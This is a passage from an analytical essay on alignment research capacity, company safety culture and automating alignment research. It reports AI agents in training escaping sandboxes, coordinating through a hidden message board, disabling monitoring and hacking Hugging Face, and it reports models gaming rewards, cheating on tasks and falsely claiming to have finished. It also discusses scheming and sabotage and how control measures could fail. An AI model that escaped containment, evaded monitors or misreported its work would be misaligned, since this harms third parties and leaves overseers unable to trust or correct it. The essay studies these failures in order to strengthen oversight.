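Replacing the 85 with the 373 would bring the technical total to about 900. But Glass.ai also counted people who secure AI products or protect users' mental health, so the number working on alignment itself is smaller. By spring 2026, nobody had published a comparable count of the whole field for that year.

### From newcomer to independent researcher

MATS, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, is the best documented way into alignment research. It pairs newcomers with established researchers and pays for their living costs and computing power. It has trained over 500 people since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS*.

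MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of extension applicants. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists an application deadline of 7 June 2026 and a programme running from 28 September to 4 December. If the extension starts about two weeks later, as it usually does, fellows who receive it will finish between June and December 2027, 12 to 18 months after the application deadline.

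MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, and that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications in four years. About one in ten alumni co-founded an organisation or research team, including Apollo Research. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of an earlier group were working full time on AI safety within five months, and that 75% had published something, counting blog posts and code. All these figures probably overstate the programme's success. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that the 123 people who answered a 2025 survey were volunteers, and that successful alumni were heavily over-represented. Many fellows might also have entered the field without MATS, which chooses them from a large pool of applicants.

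The field has enough applicants but too few experienced people to supervise fellowship graduates. Organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 people in total to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers counted the year before, and many programmes still rejected more than 97% of applicants. Organisations without enough supervisors hire only people who can already work alone.

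This limits how fast money can enlarge the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each experienced researcher trains three newcomers, who need three years before they can supervise others. If three quarters of them stay in the field, the share MATS reports, the number of supervisors grows 3.25-fold in three years, or 48% a year. That is more than twice the present rate, so the field could grow faster than it does now. But even with an unlimited budget, growing tenfold at that rate would take almost six years.

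### Research that has to happen in order

Extra researchers help most with work they can divide. A commenter on *Could we automate AI alignment research?* contrasted two situations. In the easy one, researchers need millions of hours to extend something they already know how to do, such as labelling the parts of a neural network. In the worrying one, they do not know what a solution would look like.

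In the second situation, each step of progress often depends on earlier ones. Baker and colleagues had to see a model learn to hide its cheating before anyone could study which training methods avoid this. Some experiments also have to wait for the next model.

Suppose a project would take one person ten years, four of them on steps that must be done in order and six on work that people can share. With N researchers it would take 4 + 6/N years, which is seven years for two people and 4.6 for ten. A thousand people would still need just over four years. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

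Starting early on the steps that must be done in order is useful, even with few people. A reply to the forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* named conceptual research and policy as work that AI will find hard to speed up. It also suggested working now on problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can speed up, such as the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. An early start matters most towards the hard end of Martin's scale, where theory has to come before experiments and a late surge of hiring would not help much.

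### Does hiring matter once AI does the research?

Some people think today's human alignment research hardly matters because most of the important work will happen in the crunch period, when AI systems can do it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls the assumption behind this view an additive model, in which people do some of the necessary research, AI does much more, and only the total counts. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' work, so better human understanding makes all of the AI labour more useful.

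Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 100,000. The table shows how much 500 more people would add under each model, and under a mixed model in which output is H⁰·³ × A⁰·⁷, where H is the number of people and A is the amount of AI labour. The units differ between rows, so only the gains are comparable.

| Model | Output with 1,000 people | Output with 1,500 people | Gain |
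|---|---|---|---|
| Adding: H + A | 101,000 | 101,500 | 0.5% |
| Mixed: H⁰·³ × A⁰·⁷ | 25,100 | 28,400 | 13% |
| Multiplying: H × A | 100 million | 150 million | 50% |

The case for adding AI labour is that there are few human researchers and they work slowly. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that if alignment needs a lot of labour quickly, humans may not be able to supply it. AI may also take over the supervising. Another reply to the forum post predicted that human supervisors would not be the bottleneck for long, and that better oversight tools would help more because they let people use stronger models safely on every problem at once. There is also some early evidence that AI can come up with good ideas. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a method found by its automated researchers had outperformed ideas from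 experienced people.

The case for multiplying is that alignment research has no set of known answers to check results against. Lermen (2026) argues that automation favours capabilities research, because gains there are easier to score and verify. Current models are also poor judges of their own work. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that they are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". He and other researchers knew of no public test of whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research alone. One user who replied to the forum post found language models valuable only on questions he could almost answer himself, because only then could he spot a wrong answer.

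Human judgement can fail, too. Transformer describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that helped to steer the field for nearly 20 years, even though it contained clear evidence of fraud that experts failed to notice.

The disagreement is about how much AI work one person can check. If each person can check the output of 20 AI researchers, 1,000 people can use only 20,000 of the 100,000, and 500 more people would raise useful output by half. If each can check 200, the original 1,000 can cover all 100,000, and extra supervisors add almost nothing. People currently seem closer to 20, since OpenAI's agents still often need human help. Better oversight tools could raise that number within a year or two.

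A planner can hire without knowing which model is right. A planner who thinks the multiplying model has only a 20% chance of being right should expect 500 more people to raise output by about 10% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5%).

Under the adding model, the research that the new people do beforehand adds little. Over three years, 500 researchers do 1,500 years of work, which AI labour equal to 100,000 researchers would finish in under six days. But this holds only for work that the AI systems can divide among themselves. If a theory needs four years of steps that must be done in order, 100,000 AI researchers at the end can't replace those years unless each of them also thinks and experiments much faster than a person.

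### Moving staff instead of training them

A company can also move existing staff to safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that the risk of attacks on its systems was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

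Anthropic again moved staff to safety work in the autumn. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards when it announced on 30 November that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, would follow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the six-week delay to its next model to make these moves. Glass.ai had found only 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, so the transfers are large even allowing for an undercount.

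The industry as a whole has an even larger reserve of people who could move to alignment research. A tenth of the employees at the four companies in Glass.ai's count would be about 1,100 people, more than all the technical safety researchers counted in 2025. Not all of them would have the right skills, but moving them would also take labour away from making models more capable.

| Type of worker | Lead time | Latest start if needed by March 2028 | Latest start if needed by the end of 2029 |
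|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer moved within a company | About six weeks | Early 2028 | Mid-November 2029 |
| New researcher trained through a fellowship | 12 to 18 months | September 2026 to March 2027 | Mid to late 2028 |
| Researcher who can supervise others | Three years (assumed above) | March 2025 | End of 2026 |

Transferred engineers are most useful where people already know what to do. Anthropic's spring effort closed unnecessary accounts, blocked outgoing network traffic by default and retired old systems. Good engineers can learn such jobs quickly. It is much harder to transfer them to working out whether a model that passes every test is hiding something, because that takes research judgement that few people have. Even checking training environments for flaws takes some of that judgement. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms,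 which left faulty environments in use too long.

Transfers also do not add experienced alignment researchers, so newly moved staff compete with fellowship graduates for the same supervisors. Training more supervisors now would therefore make a later emergency transfer more useful. A company's transfers do not help the governments and outside evaluators who are supposed to check its work, and the company can move everyone back when a rival gets ahead.

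### When safety hiring speeds up capabilities

More safety researchers might also make AI more capable, which would shorten the time left to solve alignment. Martin's example was RLHF. A safety reputation also attracts talented people to a frontier developer, whatever they end up working on. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of a practice they considered responsible. He believes this pressures rivals to behave better, especially when Anthropic leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the strategy makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that it is not worthwhile if the safety standard at the top is still inadequate.

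Ordinary hiring would probably speed up capabilities research only slightly. Suppose the field adds 500 people to its 600, and a tenth of the new people's work ends up improving capabilities. Safety research grows by 83%, while the four companies gain the equivalent of 50 people on a staff of more than 11,000, or less than 0.5%. But averages can be misleading, because a single technique like RLHF can matter more than thousands of person-years of ordinary work.

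The objection is therefore a reason to be careful about where new people go. It is strongest for jobs at frontier developers on methods that also improve products. It is much weaker for theory, independent testing and government jobs, and those areas also cannot fill gaps by transferring engineers from a product team.

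## Can a company's safety culture be built late?

A company can move a hundred engineers to safety work within weeks, but their warnings achieve little if managers ignore them. How managers respond depends largely on the company's safety culture. If alignment is easy, a weak culture will mostly cause recoverable accidents, but if alignment is harder, the company may get few warnings before a failure it can't undo.

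### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster and defined it in a 1991 report, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4). By that definition, an organisation has a safety culture if its characteristics and its people's attitudes ensure that safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers how managers run the organisation and how staff think, because good rules fail if staff don't believe in them.

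INSAG-4 included a list of questions for assessors. The agency's later guidance recommends five sources of evidence: documents, questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and direct observation. Assessors look for conflicts between these sources. If the written policy requires staff to stop work when in doubt, but nobody remembers anyone doing so, the policy probably does not describe how the plant runs. Accident counts are of little use because serious accidents are rare. Reports of minor problems are also hard to interpret, since a rise may only mean that staff have become more willing to report them.

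### How NASA's standards slipped

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on 65 of the 79 flights with usable photographs. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of Challenger, the shuttle NASA lost in 1986. Schedule pressure made this worse, because NASA had promised to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers even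 received a screen saver that counted down to the date. When a large piece of foam hit another shuttle's booster rocket in October 2002, NASA kept flying while it studied the problem.

Engineers asked three times during Columbia's flight for pictures of the damaged area, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual requirement is to prove it is safe.

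The shuttles did not fly again until July 2005. The tank shed a large piece of foam on that flight too, and NASA waited another year before the next one. Even long efforts to repair a safety culture may not last. NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff still depended on the programme for their funding. The board saw many of the same causes in the Columbia accident as in Challenger, seventeen years earlier.

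### Why an AI company's habits are slow to change

New staff learn what a company really wants from the people around them. At OpenAI's planned rate of hiring, nearly half the people there at the end of 2026 would have joined that year. Rewards matter too, because a launch helps someone's career, but people usually don't notice when a cautious decision prevents an accident.

Someone on call at night needs the authority to stop a training run that costs millions. A company can grant that authority in a day, but staff learn whether it is real only when a colleague uses it and they see whether managers back the decision. Bad news also has to pass through several people, each of whom may soften it or assume somebody else is handling it.

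Owners decide who can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him but too little support inside the company. Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. That arrangement has not yet faced a comparable public crisis.

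### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability by having them attack practice programs inside sandboxes, which are isolated computers. One such test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible.

In its technical report, OpenAI traced the incident to training runs in May. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but those that could not find a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software. They later used the same service to reach the internet.

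OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack:

| Date (2026) | What staff or monitors saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders who later handled the incident |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
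| 5 July | The service had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its software and login credentials that its users had exposed online. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted it the next day as a customer. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and announced it a day later.

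According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical".

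The responders gave their advice on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Stopping that run would not have been enough by itself, because the attack came from runs that started on 7 July. But the responders already knew about the message board, which the leaders handling the crash still did not know about eight days later. The run also continued because nobody had shown it was dangerous, much as Columbia's engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

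Almost all the evidence about people's decisions comes from OpenAI. METR's three investigators spent six days on site, and their agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR also acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. The Columbia board, by contrast, held more than 200 formal interviews and read some 30,000 documents. Without a similar investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger or felt pressure to keep the test running.

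California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and if the case proceeds, the state's lawyers could demand the internal messages that were outside METR's scope. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta blaming an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He has not yet proved this in court. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

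### Pauses and new rules

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training reached the live internet. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

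OpenAI also changed its rules so that responders to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June. OpenAI is also spelling out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It says that by November a model needed a safety review before moving to each new stage, and that the company considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

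The new monitoring seems to work better. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through it, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. The September escape is a fairer test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

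But that escape also meant containment had failed again two months after the attack. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's finding, reported in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company can evidently install alarms and rewrite its procedures in weeks, but it will take longer to learn whether staff would stop an important run on an ambiguous warning when a release date is near.

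### What Anthropic's preparation caught and missed

Anthropic had started some of this work before any public incident. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after fixing them.

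Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This is decent evidence that cleaning up the environments helped, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself.

Yet on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. An outside testing environment had internet access by mistake, so the models did not need to break out. Anthropic had been relying largely on the environment's configuration and had not properly extended its monitoring to tests run by others. In one case, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the model recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, then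 convinced itself it was in a simulation. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest incident, which happened in April. OpenAI identified its own agents' role about nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face, though Hugging Face's disclosure helped. The company that had prepared more was therefore slower to detect the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar lapse at Anthropic, a gap in its biological weapons filters that lasted eleven months.

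Both companies had monitored much of their training and internal coding but left gaps in their tests. Their preparation protected them in the areas they had thought to check. The comparison cannot show which culture is better, because they tested different models in different conditions. But Anthropic chose when to freeze its training environments, while OpenAI made its largest repairs after its agents had harmed another company.

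### Can one careful company raise the others' standards?

Anthropic has long argued that if a careful company adopts a safety practice and still succeeds commercially, customers, job applicants and legislators will expect the same of its rivals. It calls this a "race to the top". In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's offer to accept embedded evaluators, which OpenAI matched, fits the theory too.

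Timing alone does not prove Anthropic caused the change, because the British government was also pressing companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Companies' standards can also fall together. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even if competitors did not.

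But staying near the front to have this influence also speeds up the field, as Amodei concedes. Anthropic had a version of Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Supporters of this strategy can cite this as proof that one company's restraint achieves little. Critics can answer that Anthropic has since become one of the companies that others are racing. If alignment is easy, the extra speed does little harm. If it is moderately difficult, better standards might justify losing some time, but if it is hard, a careful leader mainly makes the danger arrive sooner.

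The theory also works best for practices that outsiders can see. Customers would not have noticed whether either company monitored its hacking tests. OpenAI's disclosure of a failure prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July. Companies could learn from one another more regularly if they followed METR's proposal, described by The Decoder, to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst, ideally with independent researchers.

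### Shareholders and people who speak up

Anthropic issued a prospectus in October, and OpenAI has also been preparing to go public. Public shareholders may make pauses harder to justify. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Managers close to a target apparently reached it partly by raising workloads and cutting spending. An AI company close to a revenue target could similarly delay an expensive safety check, although the legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus discourages this.

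Employees are often the only people who know a check did not happen. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped write the 2025 warning about chains of thought and had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak said the company told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The three wrote that their dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak", which could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons.

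California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. It bars large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law does not appear to protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. At least one group of embedded evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

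Aviation offers a stronger model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and the regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. An AI company could copy that rule within weeks, but its staff probably wouldn't rely on it until they had seen several colleagues report unwelcome news and keep their jobs.

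## What must be ready before AI does most of the alignment research?

Frontier developers expect AI systems to do a growing share of their alignment research. Most of that work would fall in the crunch period, when AI can do most of the research but people can still oversee it. AI would probably also be speeding up capabilities research, so the period might last only months. A company that had not prepared could spend those months writing tests, securing its models and arguing over how to allocate its chips.

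### Why people alone may be too slow

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems and another in which they help people keep AI safe. He is most afraid that the capabilities loop will speed up while a few slow human researchers still do all the safety work.

Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and leaves alignment research as it is. A year's progress in capabilities then takes about five weeks, during which alignment researchers get five weeks of work done. Unless alignment is easy, an AI company must either stop and wait for them or carry on without a solution. Carlsmith supports holding back, but he doubts that companies and governments would do it for long, so he wants alignment research to speed up too.

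In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed aiming for an AI system that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The system need not be superintelligent, so it should be easier to align than a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that people who could align a superintelligence unaided could also build this weaker system, and would then finish sooner with its help. People who couldn't align a superintelligence unaided might still manage to build the weaker system. Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control would be able to do top-level alignment research, so somebody will probably have access to such help before humans lose control. But the period before that loss could be short, and people might not use it for safety.

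In Carlsmith's version, people can go on checking the work. Josh Clymer's similar analysis covers the point where a developer trusts AI enough to replace its human researchers. In his 2025 plan for a fictional developer called Magma, the company keeps making its models more capable until AI substantially speeds up its research. Meanwhile, it spends most of its safety resources on warning others about the risks, preparing to get safety research from AI, and building very strong security. If Magma cannot make AI trustworthy enough to replace its researchers, one fallback is a long pause coordinated with other developers. Like Anthropic's "race to the top", the plan also brings the crunch period closer.

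Carlsmith considers ways to do without automated researchers. Alignment may prove easy, or powerful AI may arrive late enough for people to do the work themselves. Governments might agree to a long halt. Scientists might use AI to simulate human brains, which would produce researchers who work fast and have human values. He thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these.

### Which research people can judge

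Carlsmith thinks that for AI to do most of the alignment research, people must be able to evaluate the research, AI must not be able to sabotage it, and developers must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. He gives evaluation the most attention, because a developer who can't tell good work from bad can't train a model to do good work, or know when it has. How hard the research is to evaluate depends on what kind it is.

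| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | They check whether the number went up | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Experimental science | They check whether a theory fits the data and predicts new results | Finding out which kinds of training lead a model to deceive |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Deciding whether all the evidence adds up to a good case that a model is safe |

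People have a good record of judging experimental science but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experts can disagree for centuries. Alignment research has fewer numerical scores to improve than capabilities research does, but much of it is experimental. Carlsmith counts Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance, as testable science because astronomers could check its predictions.

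Carlsmith would therefore automate the testable work first, and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on scalable oversight methods, such as having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, or splitting a hard question into parts that people can check. Nobody knows how hard a question these methods can handle. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, however well somebody divided up the task. But he only needs people to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, which should be easier than evaluating a superintelligence's research.

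Sabotage makes all of this harder. A scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, might insert subtle errors into its research or pretend to be worse at it than it is. Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first capable models may not scheme, developers may detect and remove the scheming, or they may get useful work from a scheming model by checking everything it produces. He finds the last option frightening and would use it only briefly, for work that people can test thoroughly. When he wrote this, before the Hugging Face attack, he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming.

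### Mistakes that no one intends

The plan could fail even if every model is honest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain of AI generations in which each helps people decide whether the next is safe. They worry that the research will contain errors that neither people nor AI notice, and that a developer will then confidently release a misaligned model.

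Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human errors. Training rewards a model for work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Some will also be mistakes a human researcher is unlikely to make. For example, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

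Adding up good evidence can also go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of being a schemer and passes five tests, each of which would miss a schemer 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all five only 0.03% of the time, and the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.014%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five tests share a flaw that any schemer could exploit. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 4%, roughly 300 times as high. Tests designed by copies of one AI model are quite likely to share flaws.

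Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and the error did little harm. A developer who wrongly believes that a very capable model is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### Two experiments with automated researchers

Anthropic has tried the easiest part of the plan, improving a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents fix ten known faults in small open models, such as flattering users, lying under pressure and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on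 one chip and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring. Agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

Each fault had three to five tests, each scored by the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new model closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 40%. Methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

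On all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had not worked on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear. In follow-up runs on flattery, the agents closed between 17% and 29% of the gap.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. On all seven faults these people covered, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But each person had at most eight hours and one attempt, so they couldn't see a result and improve on it. The best agent method was also chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, so part of its score is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

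Cheating was found in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that try hard to avoid it.

In a test closer to the real plan, Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had been working to raise that version's score on this audit, and the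 released model's training had to deal with far more than ten faults. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study also leaves out faults that nobody knows how to measure, which matter most if alignment is hard.

The second experiment tested research that has no score to measure progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect changes in data that make a model unreliable. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and paid time on graphics chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, scoring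 one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering. The agents' early hypotheses were sensible and resembled the researchers' own first ideas, but they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

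Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date.

Both experiments relied mainly on Opus 4.8, which did well when it had a score to raise and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. This fits Carlsmith's ordering, but it should worry him a little, because the NeurIPS questions were experimental and he expected that kind of work to be fairly easy to hand over. In his favour, the authors had no trouble recognising bad papers, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints. Reliable AI reviewers could be used to train better researchers. But neither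 paper was good, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

### What to prepare, and how long it takes

Developers need **graded research problems** to find out whether AI can do alignment research well. The field is young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train or test on. The NeurIPS method needs questions that people have answered but not yet published, because a model may have been trained on anything public. Alignment researchers could hold back some results for a few months. They could also remove a known discovery from a model's training data and test whether the model can rediscover it. Each problem takes months of research to prepare, so a company can't produce a hundred of them in an emergency.

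A company can build automated pipelines now for work that people already know how to specify, such as writing tests, searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, and improving the monitors that watch other models. If it designs them well, it can plug in each new model on the day it finishes training. Better models will soon make much of today's pipeline code obsolete, but a head start of a few months could be a large part of the crunch period. Chen and colleagues' experiment also suggests that preparation helps. In single runs on flattery, agents with a prepared survey of earlier research closed 29% of the gap, while agents without one closed 21%.

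Security matters because a company can slow down safely only if its rivals do not have its best model. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets the model without the precautions around it. Anthropic's security drive in spring 2026 closed many ordinary gaps within a few months. Keeping out a determined state would take much longer, since it could require different hardware, isolated buildings and strict limits on staff access.

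Computing power may be a bigger constraint than Anthropic's experiment suggests. Training about 150 methods for half an hour each takes some 75 chip-hours. Chen and colleagues expect more dangerous faults to appear only in agents that work for days. If testing each method took 1,000 chips for two days, the same search would take 7.2 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. A company can move chips between projects within days if its leaders agree, but building a new data centre takes years.

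Judging the results will take experienced researchers, and they are the slowest of these resources to create.

The table starts the crunch period in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The lead times for research problems, pipelines and security are rough guesses.

| Preparation | Lead time | Latest start for March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded research problems | 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 |
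| Automated pipelines | 3 to 6 months | September to December 2027 |
| Security against ordinary attackers | About 3 months | December 2027 |
| Security against a determined state | 2 to 3 years or more | March 2026 or earlier |
| Moving existing chips to safety | Days, once leaders agree | Early 2028 |
| New data centres | 2 to 3 years | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Researchers who can judge the work | About 3 years | March 2025 |
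| A company's own promise about AI labour | Weeks | Early 2028 |
| A law that enforces such a promise | 1 year 10 months at New York's pace | May 2026 |

### Promises about computing power and AI labour

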